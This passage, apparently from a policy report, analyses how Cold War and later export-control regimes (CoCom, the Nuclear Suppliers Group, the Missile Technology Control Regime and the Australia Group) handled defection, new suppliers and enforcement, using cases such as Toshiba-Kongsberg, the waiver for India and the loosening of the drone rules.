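Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, point to conditions that made cooperation unusually easy. Members already belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger of war. Their trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of their total trade, so a defector had little to gain. The United States and its closest allies also held most of the advanced technology, so few outsiders could supply what members withheld. Marks adds that the Soviet Union and China largely cut themselves off from Western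 trade, so CoCom had less trade to police.

Members also valued the committee because it bound the others. Some West German officials thought that without the committee, Japan would be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe. The list gave Japan a polite reason to refuse when China or the Soviet Union asked for sensitive goods. German and French officials both said that companies watched their foreign competitors for illegal sales, for commercial reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that this kind of self-interest always worked.

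A final reason was American leverage over technology. US law required a foreign company to get an American licence before reselling certain American goods, and much French technology was of American origin. A firm that broke the rules therefore risked losing access to American technology as well as a Soviet contract.

### Neutral suppliers

Sweden and Switzerland produced some of the goods CoCom controlled but stayed out of it to protect their neutrality. The United States made side deals with both, and later with Austria, Finland and South Korea as the technology spread to them. By the late 1980s it had 24 such arrangements, according to Bell and Collinson in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China* (2023). Countries with export controls similar to CoCom's kept their access to members' technology.

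These countries resembled today's adherents, except that each had negotiated its own terms with Washington. The arrangement let a neutral government cooperate without publicly taking sides, but it was less dependable than membership. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment called Swedish and Swiss cooperation informal and somewhat unpredictable. Neither country wanted a sale to cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members, but neither was keen to formalize its promises.

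### Britain breaks with the China list

During the Korean War, members set up a China Committee (ChinCom) to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea than the one on the Soviet Union. The gap, which became known as the China differential, widened in 1954 when CoCom shortened the Soviet list (Kalijarvi, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, 1957). The British government thought it "farcical" to bar from China what could go to Russia, according to a newspaper report (The Press, *Trade With China*, 1957).

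At first, members got around the stricter list by using the exceptions its rules allowed. Kalijarvi reports that exceptions for embargoed goods rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes two procedures for exceptions. One required a member to consult the others before a sale and justify it. The other, which covered goods restricted only for China, required just a notice afterwards, and members used this one most in the second half of 1956.

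China also put pressure on individual members. It withheld coal and iron ore from Japan to try to get Tokyo to drop the controls, and it paid higher prices for rubber from countries outside ChinCom.

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows that in December 1955 the US National Security Council was already discussing a British decision to cut the controls unilaterally. By April 1957 Washington had accepted some easing but wanted tighter controls on the Soviet bloc in return, according to another newspaper report, *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (1957). On 7 May France proposed ending the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to free many items and tighten controls on the rest. A small group of delegates drafted a compromise, which the United States and a majority of members supported on 23 May. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected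 it, and Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

On 30 May Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain would now apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. He expected most other members to follow, according to Hansard. The differential ended that year, and ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body.

The unanimity rule let the United States block a formal change for years, but it could not make Britain keep applying the old list. Britain's defection was limited. Lloyd announced it openly, kept the embargo on everything the Soviet list covered, and promised to keep cooperating. That probably helped CoCom survive, since other members could follow Britain without giving up the common list.

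The immediate gain to China was modest. The CIA estimated that if every member except the United States moved to the Soviet list, China would save about $35 million a year, roughly 9% of its recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. The United States kept its total embargo. The CIA judged that the embargo hurt China mainly by closing the American market to its exports, because China could buy almost anything America made from other countries.

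### Exceptions in the 1970s

In the 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to reduce tensions (détente), members increasingly asked permission to sell items on the main list. Their representatives met weekly in Paris to consider these requests. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the totals.

| Year | Requests | Of which American | Refused | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
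| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 12 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 31 | $214 million |

Members approved exceptions worth only $11 million in 1967. The number of approvals later rose steeply, from about 500 a year between 1971 and 1973 to 1,646 in 1975, before falling below 900 in 1976. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions reached the thousands each year, which is a little higher than these figures show.

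CoCom's rules allowed exceptions if every member agreed, so approving one was not defection. Exceptions also let governments satisfy exporters without leaving or cheating. But members other than the United States rarely blocked a request on their own. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed. Because exceptions were granted so readily, the strict list may in practice have been a system for members to report sales to each other.

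The United States weakened its case for strictness by submitting around 40% of the requests for exceptions. It asked for so many partly because it led in computers, which made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and Soviet buyers often wanted American ones. The Nixon administration also let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which Lind and Mastanduno think probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether.

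Delays caused further resentment. Members were supposed to decide a request within 18 days, with extensions, and the United States broke that rule more often than any other member. Some allies suspected it of holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a member might object to a sale only until its own industry could make the same product. One of them said, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter."

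When American controls went beyond CoCom's, they gave firms in other member states an opening to take the sales. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. German officials cited the case as an example of Washington's inconsistency. Carter reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

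### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation began in 1981. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the computer controls. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. The contract was worth less than $18 million, according to Tech Monitor.

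Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government defended those sales by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the limits, that détente was in fashion and that CoCom did not work very well. Once Toshiba Machine believed a competitor would take the order, refusing meant losing the money without keeping the machines from the Soviet navy.

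The exporters also had to get past their own governments. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict. CoCom could not use its veto because nobody submitted the real sale to the committee.

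The violation took years to come out, and there are conflicting accounts of how it was discovered. In one version given in King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, an employee of another Japanese firm involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom. In another, the US Department of Defense noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and linked this to other evidence.

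The American government was divided over how to respond. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, the administration argued that trade sanctions would be counterproductive and that working with allies to improve CoCom would be better. In August 1987 the CIA told officials of strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Members of Congress wanted tougher action, and some smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol. According to Marks, a 1988 trade law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from exporting to the United States for three years, and barred both companies and Toshiba Corporation from US government business for the same period. Galeev and Sastry instead describe a full ban on Toshiba imports, which is broader than the ban Marks describes.

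Marks cites an estimate that the United States might have to spend up to $8 billion on new ways to track the quieter submarines, more than 400 times the value of the contract. Leaving such decisions to exporters is dangerous because the seller profits from a sale whose costs fall on the United States and its allies. The $8 billion is an upper figure, though, and some of the damage may have come from the earlier French sales.

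Galeev and Sastry say that this was also the only case of evasion to draw a strong American response, although smugglers had obtained semiconductor equipment in the late 1970s and a powerful VAX computer in 1983. They attribute the severity of the response partly to the brazenness of the sale and partly to American fear of Japanese competition in technology. CoCom's record before 1987 would have given companies little reason to expect such a punishment.

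### Did the lists keep growing?

Lind and Mastanduno argue from this history that control lists tend to expand, which makes enforcement harder and encourages defection, and that the resulting disputes damage alliances. In their account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. It then came under three pressures to widen the embargo. Soviet civilian industry supported the military, so almost any technology could look strategic. American presidents used controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with technology. Members of Congress publicised cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet army, which made officials more cautious.

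The number of items on the embargo list fits this argument only in part. The Office of Technology Assessment gives estimates, which researchers compiled from national lists and private interviews, that the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. European pressure and calmer relations with Moscow then helped bring it down to 118 by July 1958. From 1965 to 1976 it stayed between 149 and 161, so a growing list can't explain why exceptions multiplied in the 1970s. Détente and Soviet demand for computers are more likely causes.

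A count of items can mislead, however, because a single entry for computers covers far more trade as demand for computers spreads. The figures also stop in 1976, before some of the developments that Lind and Mastanduno emphasise. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory report urged the government to control design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and the Defense Department later drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed CoCom to tighten restrictions even on personal computers sold in shops.

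Their evidence shows that crises increased American demands for wider controls and that allies often resisted. It gives weaker support to the claim that CoCom's common list steadily grew. The argument about quarrels among allies is much better supported, notably by the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, when European governments told their firms to ignore American sanctions.

### How much did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

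Nobody disputes that a great deal of Western technology got through the controls to the Soviet Union. The US Department of Defense's white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes, one to obtain blueprints and single pieces of equipment for copying and another to obtain machines for use in factories. In the late 1970s the copying programme had a budget of about half a billion roubles a year, or $1.4 billion in purchasing power. Soviet agencies obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and 100,000 documents annually. They also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics between the early 1970s and the early 1980s.

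Lind and Mastanduno cite two estimates that come up often in the debate over what controls achieved. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet technology acquisition had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The calculation relied on documents from a Soviet defector who had worked in the KGB's technology directorate.

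The estimates are hard to combine. If Mountain meant the entire lead, his figure was far below the department's later one for about the same time. If he meant only the part that controls had added, both could be right. Both sources also had a stake in the answer, since Mountain had run the controls and the department wanted stricter ones. The lead also varied widely between technologies. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated an American lead of at least three years in internal memory devices and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage.

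Some writers nevertheless consider CoCom a success. Marks thinks export controls played a critical part in winning the Cold War and notes that Russia after 1989 looked more like America in the early 1950s than like the West of its own time. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they also list serious enforcement failures. Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025) reports on an article by Tregub and DeVore, who argue that the Soviet Union never fully got around the controls, whereas Russia today easily obtains Western electronics for its weapons.

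Some direct evidence supports this view. The Defense Department found that in the early 1980s Soviet agencies filled only about a third of the more than 3,500 requests for Western technology they received each year. Moscow also lobbied hard against the controls, and *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025) treats this lobbying as perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they hurt. Philip Hanson, an economist whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

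Other assessments are less favourable. The Foreign Service Journal quotes a former CIA economist who said the agency was "consistently bearish" about the controls, because the United States often failed to bring its allies along and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. A Hoover Institution summary reports that even studies designed to find the effect of controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a significant one. Analysts more often blamed the Soviet system itself.

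The Soviet system was very bad at using the technology it obtained. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle years later. Meanwhile, 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment risked missing them. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had usually moved on to newer technology.

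This makes it hard to isolate the effect of controls. Suppose Soviet factories need six years to make good use of a new Western machine once they have it. If they can buy it one year after its release, they are seven years behind. If controls force them to wait until spies obtain it three years after its release, they are nine years behind. An observer who sees only the nine-year gap cannot tell that controls account for just two years of it.

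The six years may also depend on the controls. Stolen equipment usually arrives without the maker's engineers or a supply of spare parts, so the embargo could have caused some of the apparent Soviet inefficiency. The Toshiba machines were an exception. Their suppliers updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet plant between 1982 and 1984, which may be one reason the sale did so much harm. The bias could also run the other way. If copying Western designs kept Soviet engineers a generation behind, as the historian Chris Miller argues, a tighter embargo might have pushed them to develop better designs of their own.

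Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did, and the evidence on photocopiers, computers and factory quotas makes that plausible. If so, CoCom could tolerate leaks that would have mattered far more if the buyer had been better organised.

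## What did the nuclear, missile and chemical supplier groups do when new suppliers appeared?

When new suppliers appeared, members of the nuclear, missile and chemical supplier groups usually admitted them or persuaded them to follow the rules from outside. Where neither worked, members tended to loosen the rules. Some of the new suppliers were countries the groups had been trying to keep weapons from. Governments created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to an Indian nuclear test, for example, and India can now export reactors, missiles and chemicals. CoCom's situation was more stable, with one set of adversaries and the same 15 members from 1953 to 1985.

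### The Zangger Committee and the Indian test

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members not to acquire them. It also forbids members from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to show whether anyone has diverted material to bombs.

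The treaty did not define the equipment, so 15 actual and potential suppliers met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger in the chair, to agree on a definition. According to the committee's history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), they also wanted to apply the treaty "on a basis of fair commercial competition", meaning that no supplier should win an order by asking for weaker safeguards than its rivals.

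The committee drew up a "trigger list", so called because the sale of a listed item triggers safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to use the item for explosives, accept inspection of the material involved, and impose the same conditions if it sold the item on. The committee's decisions had no legal force, but each member announced that it would apply them through its own export law, and most notified the IAEA in writing. The committee now has 39 members, including China and Russia, and last amended its list in November 2025.

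The list covered equipment but not know-how, so a supplier could still teach a buyer to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two routes to bomb material. France, a major exporter, had also refused to sign the NPT and stayed off the committee. In March 1974 American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the rules if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). One outsider able to replace the other suppliers' goods was enough to weaken the agreement, as the supplier model in the theory of denial predicts.

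Two months later India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

### A small group, and the price of including France

Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to agree. The seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but the Americans expected it to become one and approached it early. The two superpowers already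 shared an interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb, which helped.

France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or finding themselves outvoted and made to look like renegades. But France also had reasons to join. The spread of nuclear weapons would reduce the value of its own, the spread of enrichment plants would hurt its investments in enrichment, and it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. The Americans thought that Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France.

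Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus. The consensus rule, which now slows all the supplier regimes, began in this one as a concession to the least willing supplier. It kept the group from adopting its most ambitious proposal, Canada's plan for members to sell only to states that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear activities and not just the imported plant. France objected, and Washington stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating the French.

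The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, approved in late 1975, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and for consultation on sensitive cases. George Vest, an American official who helped found the group, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons by itself. The group admitted more suppliers in 1976, then stopped meeting in 1978 because members still could not agree on full-scope safeguards. For more than a decade afterwards, Washington pressed members individually, for example to refuse dual-use goods to Pakistan's nuclear programme.

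### Iraq and the rules of 1992

After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly with industrial goods that the trigger list did not cover. Members began meeting again, and in Warsaw in 1992 they finally adopted the full-scope condition and added a second list for dual-use goods, such as machine tools and lasers. The second list had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

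According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, a state without nuclear weapons can import reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment only if all its nuclear activities are under IAEA safeguards. For dual-use goods, safeguards only need to cover the activity or facility that will use them.

The stricter condition matters because uranium is interchangeable. Suppose a country mines enough uranium to run its power stations or to make bombs, but not both. If it can buy foreign fuel for the power stations, even under inspection, it can put all its own uranium into bombs. Inspectors who checked only the imported fuel would find nothing wrong.

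India was the main target of this condition, since it had not signed the NPT and would not open its military plants. For 16 years the rule mostly held. Russia sent fuel to two Indian reactors in 2001, claiming a safety exception, although nearly all other members had objected. But India could not buy uranium freely, and by 2008 its power reactors were running at roughly half capacity for lack of it. This shortage is some of the best evidence that nuclear denial had an effect, but the effect was limited, since India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, six years after the rule came in.

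### The waiver for India

In 2005 the United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, partly to gain a strategic partner in Asia. It needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive the full-scope condition, which would have required India to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India offered to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, continue its pause in nuclear testing, and apply the export lists of the nuclear and missile regimes. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted, and any one of them could have blocked the waiver. After days of pressure from Washington they gave way, and the group approved it on 6 September 2008.

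Supporters of the waiver could say that India was already a capable supplier with a fairly good record of not exporting nuclear technology, so it was better to bind it to the lists than leave it outside them. Opponents replied that India had stayed out of the treaty and was getting a benefit that other states had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. India could also keep eight reactors closed to inspectors while using foreign uranium to fuel the rest. The National Security Archive says the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

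The consensus rule helped delay a strict condition from 1975 to 1992, but it did little to protect that condition in 2008, because the member asking for an exception was the one the others least wanted to refuse.

### China joins, and keeps building in Pakistan

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. China's foreign ministry maintains in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) that the country applies stringent controls to nuclear and dual-use exports. When it joined, China had already built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and it told members that it would finish a second under an existing contract. Pakistan, like India, is outside the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards.

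China then supplied a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma, two larger ones near Karachi, and a fifth at Chashma that began construction in 2024. Beijing argued that agreements from before 2004 covered the later reactors. The United States disagreed about the third and fourth, but the group could neither settle the dispute nor impose a penalty. The reactors are under IAEA inspection, and China was doing for Pakistan, without the group's permission, roughly what the United States had got permission to do for India. The waiver for India made it awkward for Washington to object.

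Admission still did some good, since China adopted the group's lists and guidelines for its trade with everyone else, but it exempted the case that worried other governments most.

### Who may join next

India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. China has insisted that members first agree on a common rule for states outside the NPT, which in practice ties the two applications together. Whichever country joined first could block the other, because the group admits members by consensus. The group has had 48 members since 2013. India is still seeking support, and India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports one endorsement.

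India joined the missile regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China belongs to none of the three, so it could not veto India's entry.

The deadlock has limited practical effect. India can buy under the waiver and has promised to follow the lists, so it mainly lacks a vote and access to the information that members share. Technical work has also continued. Speaking for the group's chair, Tropepi (2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*) reported changes to both lists after the annual meetings of 2023 to 2025, and a five-year review of the rules on enrichment exports that found no need for changes.

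### The missile regime and its threshold

The seven largest industrial democracies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987 after several years of talks. It controls unpiloted systems that could deliver a weapon of mass destruction, including ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, space rockets and drones. Unlike the nuclear suppliers, its founders had no treaty to build on, because no international law banned countries from owning long-range missiles.

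Members divide goods into two categories. Category I includes complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems. Governments must apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these, refusing exports except on rare occasions, and may never export factories for making them. Category II covers shorter-range or dual-use goods, which governments judge case by case.

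Both numbers come from 1980s estimates about nuclear war. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, quotes an American negotiator as saying that 500 kg was the weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km the relevant distance in the smallest regions where someone might use one. The negotiators had Korea in mind for the distance. After inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter, members widened the rules in 1992 and 1993. The presumption of denial now also applies to any missile, whatever its size, that a government believes a buyer intends for such weapons.

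The missile regime grew from seven to 25 members in its first ten years. The United States sometimes made its support for applicants conditional on their destroying Category I missiles, and in South Africa's case on ending a satellite rocket programme that could have had military uses. The United States did not ask India to give up anything in 2016, consistent with its treatment of earlier members with nuclear weapons.

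### Condor

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on the Condor II, a ballistic missile meant to carry about 500 kg for around 1,000 km. European companies, many of them West German or Italian, provided much of the technology. When the Missile Technology Control Regime was formed, these companies' governments agreed to stop such sales, and the United States pressed all three partners to abandon the project. The project ended in 1990, and Argentina joined the regime three years later.

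The controls worked here because the project depended on firms in member states and no outside supplier could easily replace them. Politics also helped. Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with the United States, and Iraq invaded Kuwait that year. Spector lists nine successes of missile diplomacy between 1990 and 2003, including Condor, and says such outside events helped nearly all of them. In his account, the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when these openings came.

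### China as an adherent

China has never joined the missile regime, but in 1992 it agreed to follow its guidelines. In 1994, 1998 and 2000 it made further pledges to stop missile exports. Spector reports that Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria despite these commitments. In 2002 China published a control list close to the regime's. The United States continued to impose sanctions on Chinese companies, and the latest when Spector wrote were in September 2017.

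Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success for the regime. That is doubtful, because the United States penalised Chinese and Pakistani organisations the next year over M-11 technology.

American officials have mostly avoided accusing Beijing of deliberate policy, and say instead that it cannot police so many exporters. Spector thinks the record is too long for that to be the full explanation. Outsiders who find the parts can't easily tell whether a government is unable to control its firms or chooses not to. China's application for membership has stalled over this record.

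Since 2014 a country can also formally declare itself an adherent by writing to the regime's contact point in Paris. Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have done so. Israel, which exports missiles and drones, instead made its pledge to the United States, which in return exempts it from certain American sanctions. The countries that used the formal route have little to sell, while the important suppliers outside the regime made their promises to the United States.

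### Drones

The missile regime's founders put drones under the same threshold as missiles when few countries had large drones. By the 2010s many armed forces wanted them, and the regime's rules required the United States to presume against selling its best-known models. Israel and China, both outside the regime, were the other main exporters. American manufacturers complained, according to *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

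The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. It presented a paper to members in 2017 and proposed in 2018 to move slower drones into Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). It revised the proposal several times to meet objections, but members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat certain drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II anyway. The Biden administration kept that policy and in January 2025 gave officials more freedom to approve Category I sales to some partners.

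In September 2025 the State Department went further by deciding to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover because they have pilots (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Reuters (2025) reported that the decision cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

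This resembles Britain's break with the China embargo in 1957. In both cases, a powerful member failed to get the common rule changed, announced that it would apply a looser one, and said that it still supported the rest. Whether the drone decision counts as defection is debatable, because the guidelines leave each licence to national judgement and allow rare exceptions. But selling more than 100 large drones to one customer is hard to describe as a rare exception. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the drone rules could justify doing the same for conventionally armed missiles.

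A separate American rule of 14 August 2026 covers smaller dual-use drones. It raises the flight time at which national-security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours, and tightens controls on exports to countries under sanctions or embargo, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). One reason was that hobbyists can now get technology that only specialist manufacturers used to have.

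Two months later China revised its own controls, also using a three-hour threshold, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. It eased exports of some common civilian products and tightened those of higher-risk ones. The new rules took effect on 18 November. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that they cover parts Russia uses in its Shahed attack drones and that Ukraine welcomed them. China, the largest supplier outside the missile regime, is thus adding controls in some areas where the regime's most powerful member is removing them.

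### Did the missile rules create their own competitors?

Some critics think American restraint helped create the rival suppliers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants to go much further than the 2025 change. Its paper *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that refusing to sell drones and missiles spurred industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China. Chinese drones come without the conditions on use that Washington attaches. The paper notes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones in February 2022, not American ones.

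This argument is probably partly right. A customer who cannot buy from the usual supplier has a reason to fund another, and the new supplier then remains in the market. Denial would therefore raise the number of capable jurisdictions over time, whereas the supplier model holds that number fixed.

But the examples are less convincing than the general argument. Israel was building military drones in the 1970s, before the regime existed. Turkey and South Korea have been members since 1997 and 2001 respectively. The Bayraktar that Ukraine used carries about 150 kg, far below the 500 kg threshold, so Turkey could export it without a presumption of denial. It succeeded partly because of this gap in the rule and partly because American firms had concentrated on larger aircraft. China's drone industry also had a huge civilian market, and would very likely have grown whatever Washington allowed.

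Who supplies whom has clearly changed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, reports SIPRI data that rank the United States and Iran first and second among exporters of military drones in recent years. Iran was one of the countries the missile regime's members most wanted to keep from getting such technology. It now sells drones to Russia, which has been a member since 1995.

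### The Australia Group

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, traces the chemical supplier group to the discovery that Iraq had obtained some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments then imposed controls on such chemicals, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. In June 1985 Australia brought 15 countries together with the European Commission to make the lists match.

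The group's members agree on common lists of precursors (chemicals used to make weapons), equipment such as reactor vessels, and, since the early 1990s, dangerous microbes and toxins. Most of these goods have ordinary uses. Fluorides, for instance, are used to make the nerve agent sarin, but also in metal finishing and toothpaste. Licensing officers therefore have to judge the buyer more than the chemical.

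Sales that the group prevented are hard to identify because members keep their refusals confidential, whereas mistaken approvals tend to become public. Between 2002 and 2006 Germany, a member, licensed the sale to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that could have been used to make sarin. The German government said in 2013 that it believed they had gone to civilian uses. In January 2012, with Syria already in civil war, Britain, also a member, licensed the sale of two fluorides to a Syrian company. It revoked the licences six months later, before any of the chemicals had left the country, because of wider European Union sanctions rather than the group's rules.

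### Refusals and the no-undercut rule

Common lists don't stop a buyer from trying one member after another until one grants a licence, so members tell each other about the licences they refuse. If Belgium refuses to license the sale of a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel to a suspicious company, it notifies the other members. When the same company approaches a firm in Italy, the Italian licensing office finds the notice and asks the Belgians what worried them before it decides. This also gives the Belgian firm some assurance that a competitor won't take its order.

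Sources differ on how strong the promise is. Brockmann describes a pledge not to approve a sale that another member has refused "without first consulting that member", so the second government may still approve the sale after consulting. CSIS describes the missile regime's promise as an agreement that all members will refuse a sale if one does. Brockmann adds that the Wassenaar Arrangement only requires a government to inform the member that refused. The weaker promises are probably easier to keep, since a government that disagrees with a refusal can say so instead of concealing a sale.

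The system depends on members reporting refusals promptly, and they have often failed to do so. In 2002, US government auditors found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not share even basic information, and that members reported refusals late or not at all. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the auditors also found that 65% of the missile regime's members were not reporting refusals on time, and slow reporting has continued. Brockmann writes that secure electronic systems have since fixed some of these problems, but the officials he interviewed said that members still withhold information they don't trust others with.

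Delay matters a good deal in theory. In the earlier example with ten suppliers, each member needed about a third less security benefit to comply when the response to a forbidden sale came within three months instead of a year. If notice arrives a year late, the undercutting firm gets most of that year's sales.

Relying on adherents also has a weakness, because they don't receive refusal notices. Brockmann notes that only members get the shared information on procurement attempts, so an honest adherent may unknowingly supply a buyer that a member has refused. Sharing the notices with adherents would fix this but could reveal sensitive intelligence to governments whose controls members have not examined.

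### What the Chemical Weapons Convention added

When the Australia Group began, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons, but countries could legally own them, and the United States and the Soviet Union had large stocks. The group's members, all fairly rich countries, were refusing industrial chemicals to poorer ones because of a danger that the members had defined themselves. Many developing countries saw this as discrimination.

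The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and nearly every state has joined. It also forbids helping anyone make them and limits certain trade with states outside it. A state that refuses to sell precursors to a suspected weapons programme is now meeting a treaty obligation, which the buyer's government has usually accepted too.

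The Convention didn't end the argument. It promises its members free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, and countries such as Iran and India argued that the Australia Group's extra controls broke that promise. In 1992, as negotiations on the Convention were finishing, the group's members agreed to review their controls on states that complied with it, but they kept the group. India eventually joined. Brockmann thinks UN Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, helped all the regimes in a similar way. The resolution requires every state to have export controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, so the regimes' lists became a convenient way to meet that requirement.

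The missile regime got some help from Resolution 1540 but has no treaty of its own. That may be part of the reason its members loosened their rule on drones with so little embarrassment. Another possible reason is that drones became a normal, widely used weapon, which chemical weapons never did.

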